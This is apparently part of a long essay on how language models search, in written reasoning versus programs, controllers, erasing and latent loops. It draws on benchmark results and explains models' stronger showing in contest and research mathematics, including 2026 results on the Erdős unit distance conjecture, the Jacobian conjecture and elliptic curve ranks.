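The 8-puzzle shows how much work a correct program takes over. This one runs a breadth-first search on a board that Schepanowski and Ling gave to their models. It writes the board as nine digits, row by row, with 0 for the gap:

```
from collections import deque

def solve(start, goal):
    parent = {start: None}
    frontier = deque([start])
    while frontier:
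        board = frontier.popleft()
        if board == goal:
            path = []
            while parent[board]:
                board, tile = parent[board]
                path.append(tile)
            return path[::-1]
        gap = board.index("0")
        for cell in range(9):
            rows = abs(gap // 3 - cell // 3)
            cols = abs(gap % 3 - cell % 3)
            if rows + cols == 1:
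                tile = board[cell]
                new = board.replace("0", "x").replace(tile, "0").replace("x", tile)
                if new not in parent:
                    parent[new] = (board, tile)
                    frontier.append(new)

print(solve("431750862", "123456780"))
```

The dictionary called `parent` is the visited set, and it also records how the search reached each board. A model doing the same search in text would begin like this:

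```
Take 431750862. Tiles 1, 5 and 2 can move.
  1 → 430751862. New.
  5 → 431705862. New.
  2 → 431752860. New.
Take 430751862. Tiles 3 and 1 can move.
  3 → 403751862. New.
  1 → 431750862. Seen.
```

The program is about 250 tokens long and runs in a second or two. Writing out the full search takes about 5.4 million tokens, more than 20,000 times as many.

The program stays the same length for any starting board, and a slightly longer one handles boards of any size. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) prove that for any token limit, there is a problem size at which a program fits but a written simulation of the algorithm does not. This is because the simulation grows with the problem, while the program's length hardly changes.

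The theorem compares two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. It doesn't show that text fails on the problem itself, because a good heuristic can make the written search far shorter. It also counts only tokens, not the program's running time.

### Reasoning models against models with code

SearchBench predates reasoning models, so the gap between text and code may have narrowed since. *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) compared four ordinary models that could run Python with four reasoning models that worked in text. One pair was DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The models with code had up to ten turns, 16,000 tokens of output and four minutes of computing time per problem.

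The models with code worked both without examples and with two examples of their own earlier work. To produce these examples, each model tried five practice problems several times, and the researchers kept the solutions that helped it most on the other practice problems. The table averages the scores over the four pairs. All scores are percentages except those for word choice, which measure how different the chosen words are.

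| Task | Ordinary model, text | With code | With code and examples | Reasoning model, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown with ten numbers | 40 | 31 | 90 | 82 |
| Logic grids | 51 | 55 | 73 | 73 |
| AIME mathematics | 35 | 48 | 49 | 72 |
| Questions about a story | 56 | 49 | 63 | 54 |
| Following instructions | 35 | 41 | 50 | 42 |
| Writing under constraints | 27 | 42 | 54 | 40 |
| Correcting typos | 52 | 47 | 70 | 58 |
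| Varied word choice | 76 | 74 | 84 | 76 |

Code alone made the models worse at Countdown. Players must use all the numbers from 1 to 10 to reach a target of up to 100, and a simple program fails because there are about 670 trillion complete sequences of moves. Trying them all at a million per second would take 21 years. But there are many solutions. Adding and subtracting the ten numbers in order can reach every odd target up to 55, so a program that samples expressions, or builds them from a template, can succeed quickly. When given examples of what works, Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 27% to 99%.

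The code mattered as well as the examples. When the researchers gave two of the models examples of good reasoning in text but no code, DeepSeek V3 solved 51% of the Countdown problems and Gemini solved 39%. With both code and examples, they solved 72% and 99%, respectively.

With code and examples, the ordinary models matched the reasoning models on logic grids but did not beat them. A correct program can solve these puzzles by exhaustive search, so most of the remaining failures probably happened because the model failed to translate the clues into code. Reasoning models were far ahead in mathematics, where Gemini did only about a fifth of its reasoning in code.

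With code and examples, the ordinary models also used 10% to 81% fewer tokens than their reasoning counterparts and finished 16% to 48% sooner. Preparing the examples for all eight tasks cost less than $25 per model, whereas training R1 from V3 cost about $300,000.

### Where code does not help

A program can search only the states that somebody has encoded. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Code as Agent Harness* that perception, the physical world and human intentions are not code, although a program may work with descriptions of them. The story questions in the table are an example, since answering them requires working out what the characters saw. Gemini rarely used code for these questions, and having code without examples lowered the average score by seven points.

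An encoding can also be wrong. In the coin problem, the legal choices depend on the last coin taken, so a state must include that coin as well as the coins left and the total so far. If a program leaves out the last coin and keeps a visited set, it will treat different situations as the same state and may discard the only legal route to 229. In that case it will return nothing or a wrong answer, without an error message.

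SearchBench shows subtler errors. A* always finds the cheapest solution if its estimate of the remaining cost is never too high. GPT-4's best programs solved 57.1% of the problems but found the cheapest solution for only 28.6%, so about half of the programs that found a solution had a faulty estimate or some other flaw. On pathfinding problems, GPT-4 did better without the A* examples because it then usually wrote a plain depth-first search, which is easier to get right.

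Even a correct program is useless if the space is too large and nothing guides the search. Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, derive a limit that applies to any searcher, whether it works in text or code. Suppose the best answer is equally likely to be any of N candidates, and the search has so far gained I bits of information about it. Then:

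```
chance of naming the best answer ≤ (I + 1) / log2(N)
```

With about a thousand candidates, log2(N) is 10, so a searcher needs at least four bits to succeed half the time. With 2<sup>100</sup> candidates, the number of subsets of a 100-item list, it needs at least 49 bits. Ruling out candidates one at a time supplies information far too slowly, so the searcher needs a heuristic that eliminates many at once.

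Astorga and colleagues train language models to make good choices one step at a time on problems such as planning a delivery route. They do this even though solvers exist because, they say, an exact solver may be unavailable, too slow to call repeatedly, or absent from the system in which the model works.

### A program that keeps the tree

When a model writes a program to do the search, the program runs all of it, including the heuristic. An outside controller, such as the one in *Tree of Thoughts*, only stores the frontier and sets the order of exploration, which leaves the heuristic to the model.

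The 2023 experiment used 100 fairly hard games of Countdown with a target of 24. At each state, GPT-4 proposed several next moves. It then rated each resulting state three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", according to whether 24 could be reached from it. The program kept only the five best states at each of the three levels.

| Method, GPT-4 in May 2023 | Solved |
|---|---|
| One chain-of-thought | 4% |
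| Best of 100 chains-of-thought | 49% |
| Controller keeping one state per level | 45% |
| Controller keeping five states per level | 74% |

About 60% of the chains of thought had already gone wrong after the first move, often because a choice such as 4+9 left no way to reach 24. A controller that kept only one state per level could never return to an alternative, yet it solved 45% of the puzzles. Much of the gain therefore came from listing several moves and judging them before choosing one. Keeping alternatives raised the success rate to 74%.

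According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the method visited about 70 states per game and called the model about four times for each, or about 280 calls for a puzzle that a short program solves in milliseconds. The result showed that GPT-4 could recognise useful moves that it did not find when it wrote out a solution in a single pass.

A controller does not always track the state for the model. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) describes a design in which the controller stores only the list of moves made so far. In its example, block A sits on B, B sits on C, and the goal is to put C on B. After two moves the controller holds the sentences "pick A from B and place it on the table" and "pick B from C and place it on A", but not the resulting arrangement of the blocks. A simulator tests whether the moves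 reach the goal, but the model that suggests the next move must work out the arrangement itself.

### Fewer states with a learned guide

A controller that relies on the model for every move can miss the right one. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?*, designed SEAL to avoid this. At each state, SEAL first asks the model to solve the rest of the problem directly and checks any answer. If that fails, SEAL breaks the problem into the possible next states, asks the model which are worth pursuing, and explores the most promising first. A stricter version, SEAL-C, tries the model's suggestions first and then every remaining legal move, so it always finds a solution if one exists.

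The table gives the share of problems solved and the average number of states visited. "Model proposes" is a controller like the one in *Tree of Thoughts*, with results averaged over three models. The SEAL figures are for GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Countdown, target 24 | 5×5 crosswords | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first program | 100%, 1,623 | 100%, 4,129 | 100%, 18,532 |
| Model proposes | 54%, 95 | 45%, 26 | 0%, 64 |
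| SEAL | 100%, 40 | 100%, 76 | 100%, 161 |

SEAL visited at least 97% fewer states than the depth-first program and still solved every puzzle. GPT-4o-mini solved few of these puzzles alone, but its judgement of states was evidently a strong heuristic. This is what one would expect if the model could roughly identify promising states but could not manage the search. SEAL does not save computation, however, because it makes several model calls for each state, whereas a program checks a state in microseconds.

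Lin and colleagues also removed the program and described SEAL's strategy in the prompt. On the 24 game, GPT-4o solved 13% in ordinary chain-of-thought and 31% with the strategy. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, went from 62% to 70%. DeepSeek-R1 went from 85% to 95%, but on only 20 games, so the difference is two games. So for reasoning models, most of the controller's advantage had disappeared by early 2025 on four-number Countdown, where a complete search is small enough to fit in a trace.

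### Why a stored tree does not prevent repetition

A controller that records every state it visits can still keep returning to the same strategy. *Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search* (Cheng, 2026) groups states that follow the same strategy into "basins". With the numbers 1, 11, 11 and 13, for example, subtracting 1 from either 11 leaves 10, 11 and 13, so both moves belong to one basin. For story questions, where no exact rule is available, a language model summarises the main hypothesis of each attempt, and a classifier decides which hypotheses match.

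On 300 story problems, Cheng ran a *Tree of Thoughts* search with gpt-oss-120b and calculated how many basins it would have visited if it had spread its effort evenly. The result was only 38% of the number of states generated. Wrong searches were about as concentrated as right ones, so concentration did not indicate that the search had found something good. The model kept proposing the same ideas in different words, and a visited set that checks only for identical states cannot detect these repeats.

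Cheng's remedy subtracts a penalty from a state's score if the search has already chosen its basin. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of earlier choices, so the search can still return to a familiar basin if a state there scores high enough. With the same budget, accuracy on the 24 game rose from 43% to 65% for Qwen3-27B and from 66% to 72% for GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4, accuracy fell from 67% to 61% because the penalty drove the search away from good basins. A version that penalises promising basins less scored 70%.

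The explanation fits the story problems less well than it seems to. On these problems, the penalty raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.0%, but the search visited almost exactly the same number of basins as it did without the penalty. The penalty may have helped by changing which states the search kept rather than by making the search more varied.

### One long search or many short calls in board games

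The cleanest comparison between search that a model writes out and search run by an outside controller uses the same model for both. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer at Google DeepMind using only text records of chess, Connect Four, Hex and a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. The model can list legal moves from a position, estimate the chance of winning after each one, and write out the position that a move produces.

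In the external search, a program grows a tree of positions and calls the model to extend it. In chess, the program did not contain the rules, so the model supplied the legal moves and the new positions and determined when the game was over. In the internal search, the model writes out a whole tree in a single call, in depth-first order, and then picks a move. The researchers trained it to do this on trees they built with the help of Stockfish, a leading chess program.

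| Chess player | Estimated Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Model without search | 2923 |
| External search, 100 simulations | 2988 |
| External search, 1,000 simulations | 3157 |
| External search, 2,000 simulations | 3209 |

A player with an Elo lead of 65 points has an expected score of about 59%, and a lead of 286 points, the gain from 2,000 simulations, raises that to about 84%. The ratings are estimates, because the researchers calibrated them on games played too fast for the searching model.

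The internal search also made the model stronger, and a larger tree helped more. In one position, the model first preferred a pawn move, then looked one step further along its three best lines and found the only winning move. The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions.

The largest tree in the internal test had 20 positions (four moves and four replies to each), while the external search used up to 2,000 simulations. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is better for the same amount of computation. The researchers kept the internal trees small partly because of text length. They left the largest planned tree, three levels deep and five moves wide, out of the training data because it did not fit in the context.

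It does show that a written search can be reliable when the model tracks states almost perfectly. This model updated the board correctly in at least 99.6% of test positions, including random ones unlike any real game. Its accuracy came from specialised training on a very large number of positions, and it cannot hold a conversation.

### Erasing finished branches

A controller keeps failed branches out of the model's text, but a simple rule that deletes text the model no longer needs can give the same benefit in a single trace. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers to write three special markers. The first starts a piece of work, the second separates the work from its result, and the third comes after the result. When the model writes the third, the system deletes the work and all three markers, leaving only the result. Pieces of work can be nested, like function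 calls in a program.

In the Countdown search for 10 from 2, 3 and 5, the model would try 2×5, open a subtask for the two attempts that follow, and close it with "2×5 fails". Only that result would stay in the text. The search then needs to keep only the current path and the results of moves already tried along it. With five numbers, that is at most 40+24+12+4 = 80 lines, or about 2,400 tokens at 30 tokens per line, compared with 1.76 million for a plain trace of the full search.

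Yang and colleagues measured the longest text the model needed at any moment while solving search problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. The problems included logic formulas with "for every", which extend satisfiability by requiring the formula to hold for every value of some variables, and Einstein's puzzle, a logic grid with five houses.

| Problem | Plain trace | With erasing |
|---|---|---|
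| Satisfiability, 10 variables | 13,804 tokens | 2,507 tokens |
| Formulas with "for every", 10 variables | 151,661 tokens | 649 tokens |
| Einstein's puzzle, 5×5 | 151,192 tokens | 3,335 tokens |

A 25-million-parameter model with erasing solved 97% of the Einstein puzzles. On satisfiability problems with ten variables, the model with erasing was always right, while the model with plain traces was right half the time, no better than guessing. Both did equally well on small problems, so the difficulty was that the plain trace had become too long for the model, not the method of search.

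Erasing reduces the computation needed for attention, but not the number of tokens the model has to write. Each new token is compared with at most 2,400 earlier ones, which cuts the total number of comparisons by a factor of more than 300. The five-number search still requires 58,600 correct states, and any wrong verdict stays in the text after the model has erased the evidence against it. But if errors become more frequent as the text grows, as they appeared to do for GPT-4o on permutation puzzles, keeping the text short should reduce them.

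The rule suits problems in which different branches rarely reach the same state. In the 8-puzzle, many routes lead to the same position, and deleting a failed branch also deletes the record of the positions visited in that branch. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) proposes combining PENCIL's erasing with a memory outside the text, which could hold such a record.

### Searching without writing

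In latent reasoning, a model does its intermediate work without writing any text, by passing its internal activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing an answer. A model searching in text has to explore branches one at a time, whereas activations can represent several partial solutions at once, as they did in the small networks that learned to merge paths through a graph. The repeated passes also add nothing to the context.

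Hard problems slow these systems down too. Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, studied looped models of four designs on Sudoku, mazes, Countdown and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Such a model usually starts from arbitrary activations. The researchers varied the starting point for a single puzzle and counted how many loops the model took to settle on an answer. On hard puzzles, a tiny change in the starting point could increase the number of loops many times over. When the researchers coloured a map of starting points by the number of loops, it formed a fractal, a pattern with fine detail at every scale, and harder puzzles produced more intricate patterns.

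The researchers translated the activations back into puzzle states and found that the slow runs lingered near answers that were almost right, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a maze route ending in a wall. These points attract the model weakly, and it then moves away. Runs that passed through more candidate answers were also the most sensitive to the starting point. Moving from one near-solution to another resembles backtracking, although the model has no explicit list of branches.

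Lai and colleagues conclude that hard problems inevitably cause such slowdowns. They tested a handful of looped models trained on puzzles, but did not test large chat models that reason in text.

They also watched the behaviour emerge as a small looped transformer learned to solve eight equations in eight unknowns. Each unknown can be 0, 1 or 2, so there are 6,561 possible answers. Early in training, the model settled quickly and smoothly, usually on a wrong answer. After about 150,000 training steps, it stopped getting stuck on wrong answers and began to reach the right one by longer and less predictable routes. The unpredictability came only from the unknowns that take several steps of elimination, not from those the model could find by direct substitution.

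## Comparison with mathematics, where chain-of-thought does well

Some models that did badly on puzzles in 2025 were very good at contest mathematics. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, all newly released so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest and outperformed the top 1% of human participants. Yet GPT-5 solved only 5.7% of the hard logic-grid boards described earlier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved more than 2% of the 8-puzzles in a single attempt.

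Mathematics also involves choosing among possible steps and abandoning those that fail, so it is not obvious why the same models do better at it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the "intellectual whiplash" of reading about the accuracy collapse reported by the Apple group and then about Olympiad gold medals.

### Which tasks gain from written reasoning

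The evidence that chain-of-thought suits mathematics is older than reasoning models. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, went through the papers of three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with answering directly. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons, which the group sorted by type of task:

| Type of task | Average gain from chain-of-thought (percentage points) |
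|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logical reasoning | 6.9 |
| Everything else | 0.7 |

The group also ran its own tests with 14 models and 20 sets of questions. Gains from chain-of-thought reached 41.6 points on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Chain-of-thought helped little or not at all on questions about common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

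To find out why chain-of-thought helps, the researchers separated planning from execution. They had each model write its plan as a Python program or a set of logical formulas. Then the model answered directly from the plan, the model worked through the plan in text, or a computer ran the plan. Most of the gain from chain-of-thought came from working through the plan in text, and little came from having a plan. In most settings, running the plan on a computer did better still. Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought is a poor but universal substitute for a program that solves the problem exactly.

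In these results, written reasoning helps with search too, since the category with the largest gain includes finding the shortest path in a graph. But the averages only compare a model with and without written reasoning, so they don't measure how its accuracy changes as problems grow. The plan for a school word problem is a few lines of arithmetic, and executing it takes a few more. The plan for a puzzle may be as simple as "try every move", but executing it can take thousands of lines.

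### Contest results in 2026

Models learned to find answers before they learned to write proofs. The models in *MathArena* scored below 40% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students that requires complete proofs. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points that year. RedNote's dots-note-3.0 became the first AI model to earn all 42 in July 2026, according to *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026).

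The Ukrainian news report *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) says that Huawei also announced a perfect score, and that only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved one. The investor Deedy Das gave the questions to four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that each scored 42 points.

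Neither report states whether the models could run code. Code matters less here than on a puzzle, because a program can test examples but the model still has to write an argument that covers every case.

The latest puzzle tests that clearly rule out the use of code are older than these results, so the fairest comparison is between 2025 models' performance on mathematics and on puzzles. The gap between the two may have narrowed since.

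### A sum and a game

Suppose a model must add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Adding them one at a time takes 99 additions, and a model that gets each one right 99% of the time would finish without an error in about 37% of attempts. A shorter method is to write the sum forwards and then backwards underneath, which gives 100 columns that each add up to 101. Twice the sum is therefore 10,100, so the sum is 5,050.

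The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n(n+1)/2. This takes one addition, one multiplication and one division, and the same model would get all three right in 97% of attempts. For the numbers from 1 to 1,000, the formula still takes three operations, while adding the numbers one at a time would succeed in about 0.004% of attempts.

In Countdown with the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 and a target of 24, the solution is 8÷(3−8÷3), because 3−8÷3 is one third. The sum heuristic, which prefers moves that leave numbers adding up to nearly 24, ranks the correct first move, 8÷3, eighth out of 12. A search that kept only the five best states by this heuristic would discard it.

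Solving this game doesn't help with the next one. If the two 8s become 9s, the answer is 3+3+9+9. By contrast, the formula for the sum works for every n.

Some puzzles have formulas too, so the difference is not really between mathematics and puzzles. A short argument about odd and even numbers of swaps shows that half of all 8-puzzle arrangements can never reach the goal. A solver who knows this can reject such a board in a few lines instead of searching all 181,440 positions reachable from it. However, the argument only shows whether a solution exists and doesn't help find one.

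### Short solutions and short searches

Solutions to math contest problems are short, which gives a model few chances to make a mistake. Olympiad contestants get four and a half hours for three problems, so each problem has a solution that a person can find and write out by hand in that time.

But many of the puzzles that models failed have short solutions too. River Crossing with three pairs takes 11 moves, and a four-number Countdown game takes three. A short solution helps only if the model can find it without first writing out hundreds of failed attempts, and these puzzles require long searches. So solution length explains part of the gap only when combined with a good sense of which steps to try.

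### A sense of which steps to try

Most legal algebraic steps are pointless. For example, you can always add 7 to both sides of an equation, but a trained reader doesn't consider it. A model that has read a great deal of mathematics has probably also learned to ignore such steps and to associate kinds of problems with useful tools. It has no such experience with an unfamiliar puzzle, which fits the finding that models spread their effort almost at random over the options in hard Go problems.

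One experiment suggests that a few choices matter more than the rest of the text. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a larger model wrote the first token of each reasoning step and a smaller model wrote the rest. The larger model's tokens were often words like "wait", "so" or "alternatively", which set the direction of the step. They made up 2.9% of the output and raised accuracy by an average of 6.2% across the benchmarks.

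The smaller model could evidently carry out steps that it would not have chosen. But the larger model chose the direction of every step, so the experiment does not show that only a few steps were decisive. The researchers also chose those words at random many times, and a very small fraction of the resulting chains were both shorter and more accurate than the model's normal output.

A model can also judge a step without writing it down. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting large amounts of text. If this extends to search, a better pretrained model could silently reject more bad moves and write fewer states, saving tokens as a heuristic does. This is a guess, because silently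 combining facts differs from silently looking several moves ahead. Silent rejection would fit the short, sparsely branching mathematics that Luo and colleagues saw from GPT-6 Astra.

### Noticing a wrong step

Mathematical statements are connected, so one can often be used to check another. A model that misremembers the formula for the sum of the first n positive integers as n(n−1)/2 can notice the error by setting n to 1, which gives 0 instead of 1.

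Copying errors are harder to catch in Countdown. If a model copies 3, 3, 8, 8 as 3, 3, 8, 9 when it returns to the start, every later line can be correct arithmetic, and 8×(9−3−3) looks like a solution. The mistake is visible only if the model's numbers are compared with the original ones. The final answer is easy to check in both problems, so any advantage for mathematics must come from checking the intermediate steps.

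The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Li's group found that Qwen3-8B seldom caught its own false steps on puzzles, but researchers would have to measure the same thing in mathematics traces to show that mathematics is more forgiving. A false lemma can also be hard to spot, and everything built on it fails.

### Fixed sizes and familiar problems

Researchers can add a disk to Tower of Hanoi and test whether a model can still solve it. A contest problem has a fixed size, chosen so that some school students can solve it, so a model's contest score is like its score on one size of puzzle. If that size is below the point where the model's accuracy would collapse, the score will look excellent without revealing the collapse.

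This explains why a benchmark score can overstate how far a model's reasoning extends. The success in mathematics is still real, because contest problems differ from one another far more than two Tower of Hanoi puzzles do, and a perfect Olympiad score requires six separate proofs.

Familiarity with particular problems is a weaker explanation of models' success in mathematics than it was in 2025, when the Apple group found signs that AIME problems had leaked into training data. The AI companies received the 2026 Olympiad problems only after the human contestants had taken the exam, and solutions to open research problems can't be in the training data.

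Part of the gap between mathematics and search may also come from the training data. Mathematicians have published a huge number of worked arguments, and a model can reuse their techniques on new problems, but few people write out complete searches with every failed branch. When researchers trained small models on written-out searches for a puzzle, the models did learn to search on that puzzle.

### Mathematics as a search with rare hard steps

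Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat mathematics itself as a state-space search in *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In their model, each state is a statement and each move is a reasoning step to another statement. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect statements into dense clusters. Only hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, link the clusters, and the language model rarely takes them. The task is to get from a starting statement to a known target in another cluster.

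A chain-of-thought in this picture wanders around one cluster for a long time, then makes a hard step and wanders around the next. Physicists call such behaviour metastable, because the system looks settled until it suddenly moves on. Kim and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the average number of steps needed to reach the target grows as:

```
K × M / ε
```

K is the number of clusters, M is the number of statements in each, and ε measures how likely the model is to take a hard step from a statement where one is available.

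Suppose each cluster has 20 statements and only one of them has a hard step leading out of the cluster. The chain is at that statement a twentieth of the time. If it takes the hard step once in 20,000 tries, it needs about 400,000 steps to leave the cluster, and a proof with five hard steps takes about two million. Making hard steps ten times as likely cuts the total to 200,000.

Raising the probability of every unlikely step would not achieve this, because many unlikely steps lead nowhere new. Kim's group proposes a method for finding the useful ones. It runs several chains from the same statement until they have mapped the cluster, then records any step that leaves it. Reinforcement learning rewards those steps so that the model takes them more often. The exploration takes about as much computation as solving one problem without help, and speeds up all later problems. A smaller model trained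 only on the jumps between clusters can find a route in a number of steps proportional to K, however small ε was.

The group also proves a limit for a task in which the answer depends on which steps of a path were the hard ones. A learner that sees only the path and its immediate surroundings cannot learn this task with a manageable amount of computation. From nearby, a rare step inside a cluster looks the same as a step that leaves the cluster, so the learner has to explore more widely.

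This account suggests why training has helped so much in mathematics. The map stays the same from problem to problem, so a model that learns when to apply a theorem can reuse that knowledge. Little carries over in Countdown, because the useful first move depends on the exact numbers and the target. In the 8-puzzle, every slide is an easy step, so in Kim's terms the whole puzzle is a single cluster of 181,440 states. The difficulty is finding one state in that cluster, and there are no rare jumps for training to reward.

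The model leaves out much of what goes wrong in written search. It assumes that the language model knows every legal step exactly and never makes a false one. Each step depends only on the current statement, so the chain has no memory of what it has tried and cannot backtrack deliberately. The model describes how difficult it is to find ideas, but does not cover copying errors or lost branches.

### Two research results from 2026

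Research mathematics is a better test of these explanations than contest mathematics, because its problems aren't guaranteed to have short solutions. The planar unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n−1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Paul Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives slightly more pairs and conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could do much better.

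In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, its construction gives at least n<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs for some fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid uses numbers of the form a+bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems with more symmetries.

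Experts in algebraic number theory knew the tools well but had not connected them with this question. This is close to Kim's group's definition of a hard step as a rarely used link between two well-explored areas.

OpenAI says the model was general-purpose and was not set up to search through proof strategies. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the model could run code, but code could not have done the main part of the proof, because the proof covers an infinite family of arrangements. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the model's chain-of-thought, so it is hard to judge how much searching the model did.

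The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to compute a new point from each point in space. It says that if such a map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that, according to Alpöge, Akhil Mathew prompted the question and the map came out of work by Claude Fable, Anthropic's AI system.

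The counterexample is easy to check but much harder to find. The map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same place, so it has no inverse. Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the map has degree seven, so about 1,300 coefficients of its Jacobian determinant must cancel to zero. The three polynomials that make up a general map of that degree have only 120 coefficients each to adjust, or 360 in total. Tao thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

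The cancellation has an underlying structure. Tao rebuilds the map from the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any one of them can be the linear polynomial while the other two form the quadratic. Three different pairs therefore give the same cubic, which is why three points land in one place. Mathematicians worked out this explanation after the map was found. Alpöge did not publish the reasoning trace, as monkfrom.earth's *A Mathematician Used Claude Fable to Find a Counterexample* notes, so outsiders can't tell whether Fable found the map through this structure, or how much of the work code or Alpöge did.

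### Problems that need many cases

If structure makes mathematics manageable for models, they should find combinatorics hardest, because its problems often involve enormous numbers of arrangements. Results from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad are consistent with this. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's systems both solved five of the six problems and missed the last, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025×2025 grid while leaving exactly one square bare in each row and column.

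There are 2025! ways to choose the bare squares, a number with more than 5,800 digits, so a computer can't try them all. Leaving the diagonal bare takes 4,048 tiles. This pattern is optimal on grids of side 2 and 3, so a solver who checked only those would wrongly guess 4,048. On a 4×4 grid it takes six tiles, but a pinwheel arrangement takes only five. Extending the pinwheel to the large grid gives the true minimum, 2,112. A solver needs some search on small grids, an idea that generalises the result, and a proof that no arrangement uses fewer tiles.

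The perfect scores of 2026 covered all six problems, so combinatorics was no longer an obstacle at that contest. But an Olympiad has only one or two combinatorics problems, and the organisers choose ones that people can solve without a computer. The scores therefore show that models can find an idea that avoids enumeration when one exists, but not how they handle problems where nobody knows such an idea.

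The search for elliptic curves of high rank is one of those problems. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions that are fractions, apart from a finite number. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. The record was 28 from 2006 until 2024, when Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29.

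In August 2026, Alpöge and Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find elliptic curves of rank at least 30 and, three days later, 31. According to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, their prompt was relatively simple. Epoch AI had listed rank 30 as an open challenge in *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, hoping that an AI would need a useful new idea to meet it.

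That hope was not met. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column reported in November 2026 that all the new records come from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which finds promising curves by slicing a particular surface. Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist who has found several more surfaces that work, estimates that he and others have searched about 10<sup>19</sup> curves, of which three had a rank of at least 32.

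That search is too large to carry out in a chain-of-thought. Even at one token per curve, a system writing a billion tokens a second would need more than 300 years, so programs must have sifted the curves. The heuristic came from Elkies's technique, and the models helped people use it. Blair Butler, one of the mathematicians who found a rank-32 curve, thinks that settling whether ranks are bounded would take "some kind of genuine new idea".
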